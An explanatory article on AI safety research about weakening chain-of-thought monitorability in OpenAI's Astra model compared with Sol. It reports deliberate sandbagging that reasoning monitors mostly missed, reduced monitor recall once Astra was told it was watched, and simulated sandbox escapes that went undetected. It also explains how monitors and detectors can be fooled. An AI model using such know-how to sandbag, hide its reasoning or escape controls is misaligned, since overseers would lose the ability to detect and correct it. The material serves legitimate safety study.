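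When matched by length, Astra's reasoning is mostly about as informative as Sol's once there is enough of it. But users can't count on Astra writing that much. A monitor has to work with whatever the model writes at the chosen effort setting, and by that standard the loss is large.

Wording accounts for some of the remaining difference. On impossible coding tasks, Astra's short reasoning was harder to judge than Sol's reasoning of the same length. Sol tended to describe a workaround as a way round the rules, while Astra often presented it as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not proof of deliberate concealment. Using Sol as the monitor could also have contributed, because Sol may be better at interpreting reasoning like its own.

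Some of Astra's higher scores are less encouraging than they look. In SHADE-Arena, Astra and Sol leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra's actions revealed the leak more often only because Astra hid it less well. In two other tests, Astra appeared to improve on Sol because the monitor made mistakes about Sol, including false alarms over hacks that Sol had tried and then undone.

On health questions involving a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did, so a user reading them would be better informed. But Astra's reasoning disclosed the opinion's influence less often than Sol's, so a monitor reading only the reasoning would be less informed than before.

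These comparisons show that the same monitor, on the same tests, can infer less from Astra's reasoning than from Sol's. Because they compare two models, they don't trace one model's decoupling during training.

### Control and unwritten reasoning

Controllability rose much more steeply. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length because short reasoning is easier to control and Astra's tends to be short. Controllability increased on all three sets of questions behind these figures and for all eight types of instruction.

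The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra before its release, found a difference in the same direction, with 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol. Its percentages differ from OpenAI's because the two organizations used different tests. The odds improved about eightfold in OpenAI's figures and fourteenfold in AISI's. Control still weakened over longer stretches of reasoning.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why controllability is hard to separate from a model's ability to answer without writing out its reasoning. The prompt contained a trivia question and an instruction to think about anything else. GPT-5.5 and Sol both mentioned a likely answer in their reasoning. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning and still answered correctly. The question required recall more than reasoning, so Astra didn't need to write anything down to answer it.

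AISI measured unwritten reasoning with competition maths problems, which it ranked by how long a strong student would need to solve them. A model's time horizon is the difficulty at which it gets half the problems right with no written steps. In September, AISI put this at 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra, more than an eightfold increase. Its December figures show a similar gap, with about 6 minutes for Sol and 40 for Astra.

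AISI warned that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. OpenAI's tests make it unlikely that this explains the whole increase. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, including some where it had to reply immediately with a number and so couldn't write out its working in a tool call or the answer. OpenAI does not plan to offer a setting with no reasoning, though Astra sometimes writes no reasoning at other settings.

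A 30-minute maths problem isn't equivalent to 30 minutes of planning a sabotage, because a competition problem is self-contained and a plan usually depends on what the model finds along the way. So the time horizon is better evidence of a trend than of how much misbehaviour a model could manage unseen.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could hide reasoning it needed for a task. It gave Astra maths problems that took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to work on them secretly while doing a programming job. Astra solved some, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected the secret work. OpenAI infers that Astra can't hide reasoning it needs inside unrelated text. However, the monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which is easier than detecting an unknown goal. A model may also have to write out most of its reasoning for a task without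 having to write the part that would incriminate it.

### Recall under instructions to hide

OpenAI also measured recall when it told the models to do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, accuracy dropped from 84.8% to 68.9% for both models. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the reasoning caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors and fewer than 11% of Astra's.

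Just mentioning the monitor to Astra had mixed effects. In the WMDP test, the monitor's recall on Astra stayed about the same. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server, and a monitor reading its reasoning caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was present, the monitor's recall was substantially lower, even though nobody had asked Astra to evade it. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught every attack.

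Nearly all of these results come from telling a model to misbehave, so they are evidence of ability but provide little evidence of how often Astra would do this unasked. The decoy result comes closest to showing a tendency, because OpenAI asked for the attack but not the concealment.

On the impossible coding tasks, Astra's recall was lower when OpenAI told it to be less monitorable than when OpenAI told it to be more monitorable. Sol's recall hardly changed. A model that wanted to mislead its developers could therefore, in principle, affect the monitorability score they use to decide how far to trust its reasoning.

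Remarks about being tested have the same weakness. Apollo Research, which tested a near-final version of Astra, found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. If Astra writes down fewer of its thoughts, its awareness of being tested could have increased by more than those percentages show. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence either way about the model's alignment.

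### Capability as the cause

OpenAI's main explanation is that more capable models need less written reasoning and have more control over what they write. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives three reasons why the company can't rely on reasoning text as much as before. Models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and better pretraining makes them much smarter without any written reasoning. The boundary between reasoning and everything else has also blurred, because models now reason between messages to people, messages to other AI systems and tool calls, many of which developers have to supervise.

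The link with pretraining has the most support. Developers often measure pretraining by perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average loss per token)

where the loss is the negative log probability of the actual next token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. Lower is better. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that a base model's perplexity is strongly correlated with how much the finished model can do without a chain of thought.

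A plausible reason is that much human writing gives a result without the working behind it, so a model that predicts such text well has to work out the result internally. But models with lower perplexity are usually also larger, newer and trained on more data, so the correlation can't isolate the effect of prediction. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish the relationship for its own models, as OpenAI has done.

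The November 2026 study by Pachocki and others at OpenAI found the same link, and found that some architectural changes also improve unwritten reasoning. It connected higher controllability with reinforcement learning and model-generated data. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model might solve hard problems silently and still write out its reasoning whenever it can.

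### An architecture that computes more per token

draganover also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes each token through some of its layers more than once. Suppose a model has 100 layers and runs 40 of them twice. Each token then gets 140 layers of sequential computation, with no more text than before. Since long chains of dependent steps have to pass through the text only when the network runs out of layers, looping should let a model do more without writing.

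OpenAI is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't account for the difference in controllability. Looping could still have contributed to unwritten reasoning, since some architectural changes improve it, according to the company's November study. OpenAI also found that the rise in controllability was correlated with the rise in unwritten reasoning, so it may be hard to rule out architecture as a cause of one but not the other. Training two models to the same perplexity, one with loops and one without, and comparing their time horizons would settle this.

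### Training effects nobody has identified

Several facts suggest that something else changed as well. Between Sol and Astra, controllability almost quadrupled and the time horizon without written steps grew more than eightfold, which are large increases for a single generation. In March, reinforcement learning cut an open model's controllability score by more than a factor of ten, but Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI says is unlike its previous models.

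That rise is difficult to attribute to pretraining alone, because it began after pretraining ended. Reinforcement learning could have caused it by making Astra better at everything, but reinforcement learning also made earlier models more capable without the same result.

In METR's experiment, 240 examples were enough to noticeably improve control over reasoning, so a minor part of a huge training run could do the same without looking important to anyone. Possible causes include practice at following detailed instructions about format, text generated by earlier models that already controlled their reasoning, and spillover from rewards on messages and answers. The blurred boundary that Pachocki describes would make this spillover more likely.

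Accidental grading of the model's reasoning is another possible cause, because OpenAI had already found it in earlier models. Redwood Research discussed this in its review. OpenAI said it found no significant direct pressure on Astra, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't rule out indirect pressure.

Pretraining data includes a growing amount of discussion of how developers read models' reasoning, which could also be a factor. In the experiment with GPT-OSS-120B that Anwar and colleagues reproduced, training on documents alone led the model to disguise its reasons. Those documents were synthetic and concentrated on one subject, so ordinary web text would presumably have a weaker effect.

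Evidence from other developers' models bears on the dispute. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's tests of frontier models before release. According to the paper, many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly instructed to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use.

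The trend appears across companies, so a mistake peculiar to OpenAI is less likely to be the whole explanation. But the trend doesn't show that capability is the cause. Training could also be responsible, because developers share many methods and Anthropic has accidentally exposed its models' reasoning to graders. Capability probably explains a large part of the decline, but the size of the jump in Astra is still unexplained. OpenAI is still investigating what raised controllability and whether it can reverse the change in later runs.

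The answer affects what developers should do. If a particular reward or dataset is responsible, they can remove it and check whether controllability falls. If better prediction of text is responsible, the loss comes with an improvement they want, and the proxy will keep weakening unless they find training that preserves it.

### What could supplement reasoning text

The most developed supplement to reading a model's reasoning is to read its actions as well. OpenAI does this for all of Astra's internal traffic that involves tools and has extended similar monitoring to outside users. In one test, Astra had to sabotage a reconstruction of OpenAI's systems. A sensitive monitor, designed for the test and given the full record, missed almost nothing. OpenAI's production system was less reliable at giving such cases the top priority, which alerts the security team immediately.

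Actions are least informative when a model does harm by doing its job badly, because a deliberate mistake looks like an honest one. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught almost none of either model's deliberate errors on WMDP. On software tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate errors, and 2.1% when Astra was instructed to avoid detection. OpenAI says it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

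A monitor that sees only actions can also miss more serious behaviour. AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, environments that limit what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts.

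These figures leave out refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These results don't conflict with OpenAI's finding that Astra's actions are easier to judge than Sol's, because most of the tests in that comparison gave the model no reason to avoid detection.

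Outside evaluators often receive summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original, and in AISI's long cybersecurity tests of Astra, up to 80% of the summaries were missing. AISI also found that Astra's original reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, although a reader could generally follow it.

OpenAI and Pachocki both propose monitors that read the network's internal activity, and "confessions", in which developers train a model to report its own misbehaviour in a separate statement. Neither is a finished replacement for visible reasoning. In Cundy and Gleave's experiment, when a lie detector's verdicts affected training, models learned to write lies that the detector missed, so a monitor of internal activity would be safest if developers kept it out of the reward. A confession is another text proxy, so developers would need to check it against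 misbehaviour they could establish by other means.

OpenAI is also looking for training that encourages informative reasoning without rewarding concealment. Anwar and colleagues restored much of what three models had lost, but they had degraded those models in known ways. It is unclear whether their method would help a frontier model whose decline has no agreed cause.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers have a poor understanding of how well they work. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress. For now, OpenAI treats the model's own alignment as its main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. It says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations, but it gives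 no figure for the limit.
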